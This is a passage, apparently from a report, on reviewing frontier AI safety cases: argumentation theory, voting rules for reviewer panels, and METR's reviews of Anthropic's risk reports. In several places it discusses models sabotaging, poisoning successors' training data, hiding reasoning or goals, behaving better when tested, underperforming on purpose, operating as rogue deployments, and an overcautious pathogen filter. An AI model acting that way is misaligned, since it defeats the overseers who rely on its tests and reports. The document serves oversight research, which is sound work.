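A developer that cannot answer B might say that it values early benefit more. The theory cannot prevent this because it does not measure the strength of evidence. Bench-Capon and colleagues warn against confusing values with the strength, certainty or probability of an argument. An argument for early benefit that relied on one anecdote could therefore withstand an argument for caution backed by a thousand tests.

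Part of the reply is that reviewers should assess the evidence first. They could apply a standard of proof, such as one of those in the Carneades model, and admit only the arguments that meet it. The audience's ranking of values would then decide only between the admitted arguments.

An audience can also outrank an objection without refuting it. In the first ranking, B still stands after the release. In a rival approach by Amgoud and Vesic, an argument that withstands an attack also defeats its attacker, which removes the difference between outranking and refuting. Under that rule, D would fall in the two rankings that put early benefit first, as if the public could now inspect the evidence. Bench-Capon's version is better for safety reviews because it keeps the complaint on the record.

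Safety engineers are stricter about unanswered objections. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for "indefeasible confidence", a standard that does not vary with the audience. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies their method and treats a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Outranking objection B would not dismiss it, so a company that released the model anyway would have to list B as a residual doubt and explain why it found that doubt acceptable.

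### Uses in safety assurance and AI

Published safety cases for frontier models do not seem to rank values this way. Safety engineers usually make the trade-off earlier, when they set an acceptable level of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) places this step in the risk management that should support a safety case from the start of development. A developer that sets a threshold this early has not yet seen which choice would let it proceed, which is an advantage over choosing a ranking at launch. But a limit on total risk does not determine who may bear that risk or whether the public may see the evidence.

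Some work on assurance includes values in the safety argument itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists normative arguments as a type alongside others such as comparative and risk-based ones. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) point out that maximising overall safety can conflict with treating particular groups ethically. For example, a filter that blocked all questions about pathogens might reduce total risk but leave rural doctors without help. A value-based framework could show that the doctors and the developer agreed about the filter's effects but disagreed about whether it was fair.

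Researchers have also built such reasoning into AI systems. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) introduced Jiminy, a moral adviser for artificial agents that represents several stakeholders and the norms each holds. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already resolve the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint expertise resolves it. If that also fails, it gives one stakeholder priority over the others, using rules that depend on the context. Human reviewers could follow the same order and use rankings only as a last resort, although Jiminy ranks stakeholders and Bench-Capon ranks values.

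*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that a language model should suggest arguments and a separate formal solver should work out which ones are accepted. People could then inspect and revise the reasoning. In a safety review, a sceptic could swap the ranks of caution and early benefit and immediately see whether the release would still go ahead. The solver would have only six rankings to try with three values, but more than 3.6 million with ten. The language model would also strongly influence the result, because an argument it failed to suggest could not be accepted under any ranking.

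Language models also have their own values. Users of the AI adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* can set the weight of any value to zero, but its designers warn that this does not remove the value from the output, because the underlying model absorbed preferences during training. They aim for a value structure that people can see and change, and do not promise neutrality. If such a system reviewed a safety case, the model's own preferences might therefore affect the result along with the published ranking of values.

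## Combining the verdicts of several reviewers

A regulator that does not trust one reviewer to decide alone can appoint three and let them vote. But the result may depend on whether they vote on the safety case as a whole or on each of its claims, even if their opinions stay the same. Any group that pools expert opinions, such as the European Union's scientific panel on AI, can run into this problem.

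### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a safety case is acceptable only if the model's dangerous capabilities are low and its safeguards also work. Three reviewers reach these judgements:

| | Are capabilities low? | Do the safeguards work? | Is the case acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

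Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where three judges might have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

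In premise-based voting, the panel votes only on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, so here it accepts the case. In conclusion-based voting, the panel counts each reviewer's own conclusion, so it rejects the case by two to one. A chair who knew the reviewers' opinions could decide the outcome by choosing the method, so the panel should choose its method before the review starts.

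With three premises, the panel can even accept a case that every reviewer rejects. Suppose the developer must also show that it would detect misuse quickly, and each reviewer doubts a different premise. Each premise then passes by two to one. Caminada and Pigozzi's *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* discusses a defence of such results, which is that if the premises are independent, the votes on them contain everything the reviewers know that bears on the conclusion. Premises in safety work are often not independent, because a developer that rushed its capability tests may well have rushed its safeguard tests too.

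### When either barrier is enough

Now suppose that low capabilities or working safeguards would each be enough to make the model safe:

| | Are capabilities low? | Do the safeguards work? | Is the case acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | No | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

This time premise-based voting rejects the case and conclusion-based voting accepts it, so neither method is always stricter. Reviewers 2 and 3 agree that the model is safe, but each thinks the barrier the other relies on has failed. The panel could not name a barrier that a majority believes protects the public.

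### Why no voting rule fixes this

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They ask for a procedure that turns the reviewers' judgements into the panel's judgements and meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** It works for every possible combination of judgements, as long as each reviewer's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity.** It gives every reviewer the same weight.
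- **Systematicity.** The panel's judgement on a claim depends only on the reviewers' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No such procedure can guarantee that the panel answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other judgements. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that combined claim. Nearly every safety case includes a set of claims like this.

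A panel therefore has to give something up. Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because the panel votes on some claims and deduces the rest from them. The method works only if the reviewers agree on which claims are the premises. A reviewer impressed by a year without incidents might start from the claim that the model is safe and infer that the safeguards are working.

Letting the chair make the final decision gives up anonymity, the condition that every reviewer's vote counts equally. List and Pettit suggest that the chair could have this power only when the votes conflict, and that the chair's decision could be appealed.

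Discussion can also help if it brings the reviewers' opinions into a simple order. Suppose an odd number of reviewers can line up so that, on every claim, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. The majority then agrees with the middle reviewer on every claim, so its judgements are consistent. The three reviewers in the first table cannot line up this way, because each would have to stand at an end.

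The panel could instead require a larger majority and leave some questions unanswered. If it votes on *k* claims, it avoids contradictions by accepting only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. For the three claims in the first table, that means more than two-thirds, or at least seven of nine reviewers. For a case with 20 claims, it means more than 95 per cent, so a panel of 20 or fewer would have to be unanimous on every claim it accepted.

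### Voting on a network of arguments

Reviewers of a real safety case also have to judge objections and the replies to them. Rahwan and Tohmé's *Judgement Aggregation Over Conflicting Arguments* applies voting to Dung's argumentation frameworks. Each reviewer labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". As in Prakken's game, an argument can be out only if one of its attackers is in. The panel then gives each argument the label with the most votes.

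This rule treats reviewers equally and respects unanimous opinions. A reviewer who cares only about getting their own labels adopted for certain arguments gains nothing by lying. However, the combined labels may not make sense together. In an example from Rahwan and Tohmé, three people each submit a legitimate labelling of four arguments, but the vote rejects all four, so there is no accepted argument that could justify the rejections.

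Reviewers can agree on a verdict even when most of them reject each reason for it. For example, three reviewers might all distrust a model's low test scores. One thinks the model underperformed on purpose, another that the tests were too short, and the third that the developer tested the wrong version. If each rejects the other two explanations, the panel would vote unanimously to throw out the scores but two to one against each reason for doing so. The developer might then not know what to fix.

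Rahwan and Tohmé proved that no rule can always produce a legitimate labelling while satisfying List and Pettit's three conditions and respecting unanimity. Their own rule works only if there are no ties and the reviewers' combined votes are consistent. For example, whenever the panel rejects an argument, it must accept at least one of that argument's attackers. They admit this is hard to achieve in practice.

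Caminada and Pigozzi want every member to be able to defend the panel's decision without arguing against their own beliefs. They offer three rules:

| Rule | How the panel labels an argument | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | In or out only if everybody agrees, then undecided if the panel's other labels don't justify that | Every member shares each accept or reject |
| Credulous | In or out if at least one member says so and nobody says the opposite, with the same check afterwards | No member holds the opposite view |
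| Super credulous | As in the credulous rule, then in or out wherever the panel's other labels now require it | The panel leaves nothing undecided that its other labels settle |

In both versions of the dilemma, for every claim, at least one reviewer accepts it and at least one rejects it, so all three rules leave everything undecided. Whether the developer may launch then depends on who has the burden of persuasion.

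The sceptical rule can also discard a unanimous opinion. If two reviewers both reject an objection for incompatible reasons, the panel is undecided about it. That seems too cautious for a minor objection, but it is a useful warning when a whole safety case depends on the answer, as with the two reviewers who each trusted a different barrier.

### What another reviewer adds

These rules are meant to make a panel coherent, but a coherent panel can still be wrong. The classic argument that groups make fewer mistakes is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability above one half, and that they err independently. Under these assumptions, larger odd-sized groups are more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote,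 and their accuracy approaches 100 per cent as they grow.

Suppose each of three independent reviewers is right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. A majority of nine such reviewers is right about 90 per cent of the time. If each reviewer were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2 per cent of the time, less often than a single reviewer.

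The same arithmetic helps with the choice between premises and conclusions. Suppose each reviewer judges each barrier correctly 70 per cent of the time, with all errors independent:

| What safety requires | What is true | Premise-based voting accepts | Conclusion-based voting accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both barriers | Both work | 61% | 49% |
| Both barriers | Only one works | 17% | 11% |
| Either barrier | Neither works | 39% | 51% |

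Conclusion-based voting is safer when the model needs both barriers, and premise-based voting is safer when either would be enough. A cautious regulator could require a case to pass both votes, but it would then reject more safe models.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

If three reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70 per cent of the time. Secret ballots do not prevent this, because reviewers who have never met can still make the same error if they learned the same methods or read the same misleading document.

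Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's logs point to the wrong answer, a thousand reviewers who read only those logs will be right about 90 per cent of the time at best. Their verdict may then fail to meet a strict standard of proof, however many of them agree.

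Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI models from seven model families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8 per cent) and well below the 94 per cent predicted for independent judges.

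Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between pairs of answers from a safety dataset. The models averaged 71 per cent individually, but their majority vote scored 68 per cent, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five weaker open-weight models scored 71 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the six alone, because the weaker models made different mistakes. On a general test, however, the three strong models beat the mixed panel, so diversity does not always make up for lower accuracy.

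These experiments used AI judges on short questions, and human reviewers of a safety case may share more or fewer of their errors. But they often share several likely causes of error:

- **Funders.** Reviewers who all hope for another contract from the same developer have the same reason to be lenient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developer and that no payment should depend on the result.
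- **Staff.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. It recommends public registers of interests and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.
- **Methods.** Two reviewers who use the same tests will probably miss the same flaws, even if neither has any tie to the developer.
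- **Evidence.** Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

Rules on conflicts of interest help with the first two causes. They make reviewers more independent of the developer, but not necessarily of each other. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, so a panel of people from one intellectual circle might pass every financial check and still miss the same problems.

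Shared evidence may be the most serious of the four for frontier AI. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 finding about its models' capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Ten outside reviewers who relied on that survey would all be relying on the same evidence. METR could also draw on its own earlier measurements of Claude models, which adds more than another reading of the same document would. A regulator with money for three reviewers should therefore have one run new tests, one inspect the raw logs and one attack the safeguards, although each needs to see enough of the full case to judge it.

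### Majority, unanimity, veto and dissent

A panel can accept an unsafe model or reject a safe one, and voting rules trade one error against the other. For three independent reviewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the model is safe, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of accepting an unsafe model | Chance of rejecting a safe model | Chance of no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
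| One reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Majority | 21.6% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Any reviewer can veto acceptance | 2.7% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Unanimity for either verdict | 2.7% | 2.7% | 63% |

Majority voting slightly reduces both the chance of accepting an unsafe model and the chance of rejecting a safe one. Giving each reviewer a veto greatly reduces the first chance, but the panel rejects about two-thirds of safe models. Requiring unanimity for either verdict makes both errors rare by leaving most cases undecided, so someone must decide what happens to those cases. If a launch goes ahead unless the panel objects, leaving a case undecided has the same effect as accepting it. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends letting reviewers report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information.

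If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, every rule in the table has a 30 per cent rate for both errors. When the reviewers have all read the same logs, a veto therefore gives much less protection than it appears to.

A veto also gives a lot of power to one stubborn or biased person. And it can discourage reviewers from acting on the doubts it is meant to protect, because a reviewer may reason that their vote matters only if everyone else has accepted the case, and that if everyone else has, their own doubt is probably mistaken. Still, a veto makes sense when a wrong acceptance could kill thousands of people and a wrong rejection means a few months' delay. For a minor update to a weak model, a majority vote is probably enough.

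A veto removes the discursive dilemma when safety requires both barriers, because all the reviewers accept the case exactly when they all accept both premises. The dilemma can still arise when either barrier alone is enough, because reviewers who trust different barriers could all accept the case even though no barrier has everyone's support. The rules should therefore specify whether a reviewer can veto a barrier or only the whole case.

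Publishing dissents doesn't change the verdict, but it helps the decision-maker judge how much to rely on it. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, a unanimous verdict from three independent reviewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time is correct about 93 per cent of the time. A two-to-one verdict is correct only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer's. Unanimity is weaker evidence when reviewers' errors are correlated. When Kohli's nine AI judges all agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

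Reviewers can also publish separate opinions without combining them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. Readers could compare the two reviews, but the reviews were not fully independent, because METR worked partly from drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied.

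Separate opinions are most useful when they include a judgement on each premise. In the first dilemma, the developer would learn very little from a published result of "rejected, two to one". The full table would show that one reviewer doubts the safeguards and another doubts the capability tests, so the developer would know which evidence to improve and whom to convince.

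## Third-party evaluators who review but do not decide

Outside reviewers of frontier AI safety cases examine the developer's argument and publish a verdict, but the developer can ignore it. In the same way, a surveyor who finds rot in the roof of a house cannot stop the buyer from signing the contract. The reviewers are also less independent than a surveyor, because the buyer hires the surveyor, whereas the AI developer usually chooses who inspects its own models.

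A review without authority can still lead the developer to correct its argument. It can also influence someone who does have power, as when a mortgage lender refuses a loan because of a bad survey. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since 2025. Four of these reviews show how much a reviewer without a vote can achieve:

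| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's access | METR's verdict | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full drafts, written answers, one structured staff interview | Agreed, with 12 objections | Revised the report before publishing it |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other non-public material | Agreed, but found several subclaims weak | Wrote a revised version |
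| May 2026 | Very low risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causes a catastrophe by automating research | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | Agreed, but found the argument inadequate | Prepared a revised version, which METR still found inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models as of July 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreed as a best guess, but found the argument far from adequate | The report was already public, but METR now has wider access for later reviews |

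### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

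METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two months of questions and revisions. METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR needed to rely on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. A model penalised this way may keep its bad intentions but learn not to write them down.

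Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had no power to demand the correction, but got it by asking a precise question while Anthropic could still change the text.

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, with "critical" reserved for those that would probably change the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, while the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new. None was critical. METR's main remaining worry was that Opus 4 might hide bad goals by habit, without reasoning about them in writing, so that Anthropic's tests would miss them. METR thought this unlikely to create much risk, partly because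 the model's abilities were limited.

METR's checks on Anthropic's honesty were limited, and a developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but it completed only one of these interviews before publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown.

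### Two reviews of claims about Opus 4.6

In its review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, so it suspected they had missed more. It had early results from its own unreleased tests of the model for comparison.

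METR reviewed the February 11, 2026 version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version separately. METR advises readers to rely on its review of the original. This is a good rule, because a developer's first version shows how well the developer assesses risk without outside help.

The May review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. That section relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

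The miscounted answer probably mattered less than the size of the sample. If all 16 people had answered no and were a random sample of the staff, up to 17 per cent of all staff could still have answered yes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With only 15 answers, the figure would be 18 per cent. But the error is a worrying sign of how carefully Anthropic checked evidence its conclusion depended on.

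In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found the argument for it inadequate, even after seeing Anthropic's planned changes. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's launch. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any such field.

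### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. The personal blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Several others concern safeguards that would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

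Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the first of the eight claims, that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

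The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If Anthropic's methods would miss a higher risk, its low rating is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader is initially 80 per cent sure that the risk is low. If the methods give a "low" rating to 95 per cent of low-risk models and 80 per cent of high-risk ones, the rating should raise the reader's confidence to only 83 per cent. If they gave that rating to only 10 per cent of high-risk models, the reader's confidence should rise to 97 per cent.

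### A probably correct conclusion with an inadequate argument

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all four times, but in May and October it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR could still agree because the defeaters it found weakened the support for the conclusion without showing it to be false, and because it had evidence of its own.

METR's sabotage review of Opus 4.6 relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic launched the model. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot use such evidence to justify a launch, because the evidence exists only after the launch.

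A few weeks without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of six weeks without one would still be about 99 per cent. METR's reasoning was stronger where it also considered lesser incidents and signs of new abilities, since these would probably appear sooner.

The October verdict may not last long, because a more capable model could remove METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low. Anthropic would then have to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument that METR found less convincing.

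### Does METR's agreement count as acceptance?

METR had no decision to make about the models, so it did not accept any of these cases. Someone who does have to make such a decision could rely on METR's verdict, but whether they should depends on the question they have to answer.

A hospital choosing an AI model might only want to know whether the model is probably safe. METR's agreement would be useful evidence for the hospital, even if Anthropic had argued badly. A regulator who puts the burden of persuasion on the developer has to ask whether the developer has shown that the model is safe. Given the May review, that regulator should send the case back even if they believe its conclusion. Otherwise developers would learn that a poor argument is good enough as long as nothing goes wrong.

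Sending a case back can delay a useful product, which is a real drawback if the model is probably safe. But some repairs are quick. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people and offer them more detailed answer options, which might take a few weeks. The regulator could allow limited use in the meantime, citing METR's tests. It should then name the models the permission covers and say when it ends, because METR's evidence is about particular models.

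People who repeat the verdict also need to include both its conclusion and its criticism of the methodology. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed a passage on the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A company could accurately quote only "Affirms Risk is Low" and still mislead its readers by leaving out the criticism.

### Payment, social ties and control over publication

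Donations fund most of METR's work. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a significant amount of free tokens to run the companies' models. According to METR (2026), its September 2026 pre-launch test of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid and relied on access that Anthropic granted for ten business days. Anthropic could still make METR's research on Claude much harder by withdrawing access.

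Evaluators' friendships with AI company staff are harder to regulate than payments from those companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce such conflicts where possible and disclose the rest, though disclosure warns readers about a possible bias without removing it.

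Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied:

| METR's work | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | It made no changes |
| Summary of Opus 5.5 tests, September 2026 | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | It redacted nothing, though its feedback led to minor changes |
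| Study of AI-accelerated research, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's power to veto reviews can affect them even if the company never uses it. Reviewers who know that a company can block their work may soften their criticism, even without meaning to. Readers also cannot tell whether the reviews they see are typical, because the company might have blocked a harsher one.

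On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has "employee-like access" to the company. The French technology site Clubic reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings (Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

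METR published its approach to risk assessment a day before Anthropic's announcement. Under its transparency terms, METR may disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. Otherwise, readers might see no gaps in a review and assume that nothing important was missing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence for them. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

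Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its rivals do the same. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. The same problem affects METR's view, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

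Giving an evaluator more access does not necessarily give the public more to read. METR saw only a report in October and published its review without redactions, but when it saw far more in November, it had to leave out most of the best evidence.

### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. He compared them to government supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

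On independence, Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. By that standard, METR would probably have to turn down the work. METR could solve part of this problem by keeping anyone with a close personal tie to Anthropic off the team. The shared research centre affects the whole organisation and would be harder to deal with.

Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. A bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor whose findings it dislikes, but Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement. METR also cannot delay a launch while the two disagree. Breaking a public promise would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the company would decide whether to accept that harm.

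Gyges also writes that the plan is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. The four reviews offer little support for this. METR publicly called Anthropic's argument inadequate, and Anthropic did not use its veto in October to hide the same criticism. A more likely danger is that lawmakers start to think of embedded evaluators as a kind of regulator and see less need for a real one.

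METR describes its role more modestly than Amodei's comparison suggests. It describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about AI risks and how to reduce them, so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it leaves the decisions to others. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should be experts, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

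Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone is ready to audit these risks. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, giving METR the powers of a bank supervisor would not be enough, because METR would still have no agreed rules to enforce.

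Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that standards do not have to develop from private judgements. METR's November study shows how hard that is when the best evidence is also a trade secret. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

METR has been a check on Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic corrected its account of its training because METR asked about it, and readers know about the faults in the staff survey because METR found them. But Gyges is right that METR has no control over what Anthropic does next.

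### Other questions for outside reviewers

When METR reviews a risk report, the developer has already chosen the claims and most of the evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR instead made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. The assessment covered "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission.

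METR organised the assessment like a criminal investigation, considering the agents' means (what harm they could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR then wrote each company a private report. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

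An evaluator that assesses four companies together can ask them all the same questions, including ones that a company might leave out of its own report. But taking part was voluntary, so a company that fears a bad result could stay out next time. A decision-maker also cannot learn from the assessment whether any particular safety case is sound.

Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), propose that an independent party check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. They discuss who could carry out these reviews, what information the reviewers would need, how much they should publish and how their findings could guide a launch. For each question, they offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn about cost, leaks and damage to companies'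 reputations.

Compliance is often easier to judge than safety. A reviewer can check whether Anthropic published a report on time and whether the right executives approved it. But a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have passed a compliance review unless Anthropic's framework required better evidence.

Reviews also differ in how much trust they deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest level covers audits of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper treats AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

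METR's four reviews seem to belong near the bottom of this scale, because they relied heavily on documents and answers from Anthropic. Embedded staff can compare what managers tell them with what they see in the company's systems, so their work could reach a higher level. It would still be well below the highest level if Anthropic could hide a system from them without their noticing. Publishing the assurance level would help readers compare reviews, because a reviewer's agreement that the risk is low is much stronger evidence if the reviewer could have detected a lie.

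### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

Outside review is about to become more common in the United States. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

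The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December could start studying how a company works, but could not yet measure it against the new minimum. If a company drafted its own standards in January, its auditor might also feel pressure to approve them.

Anthropic says it has pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture already evaluate Anthropic, so the company may need to change little to meet the December deadline. Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, though. An auditor usually gives an opinion on whether a company complies with a standard, whereas METR mostly investigates open questions about risk.

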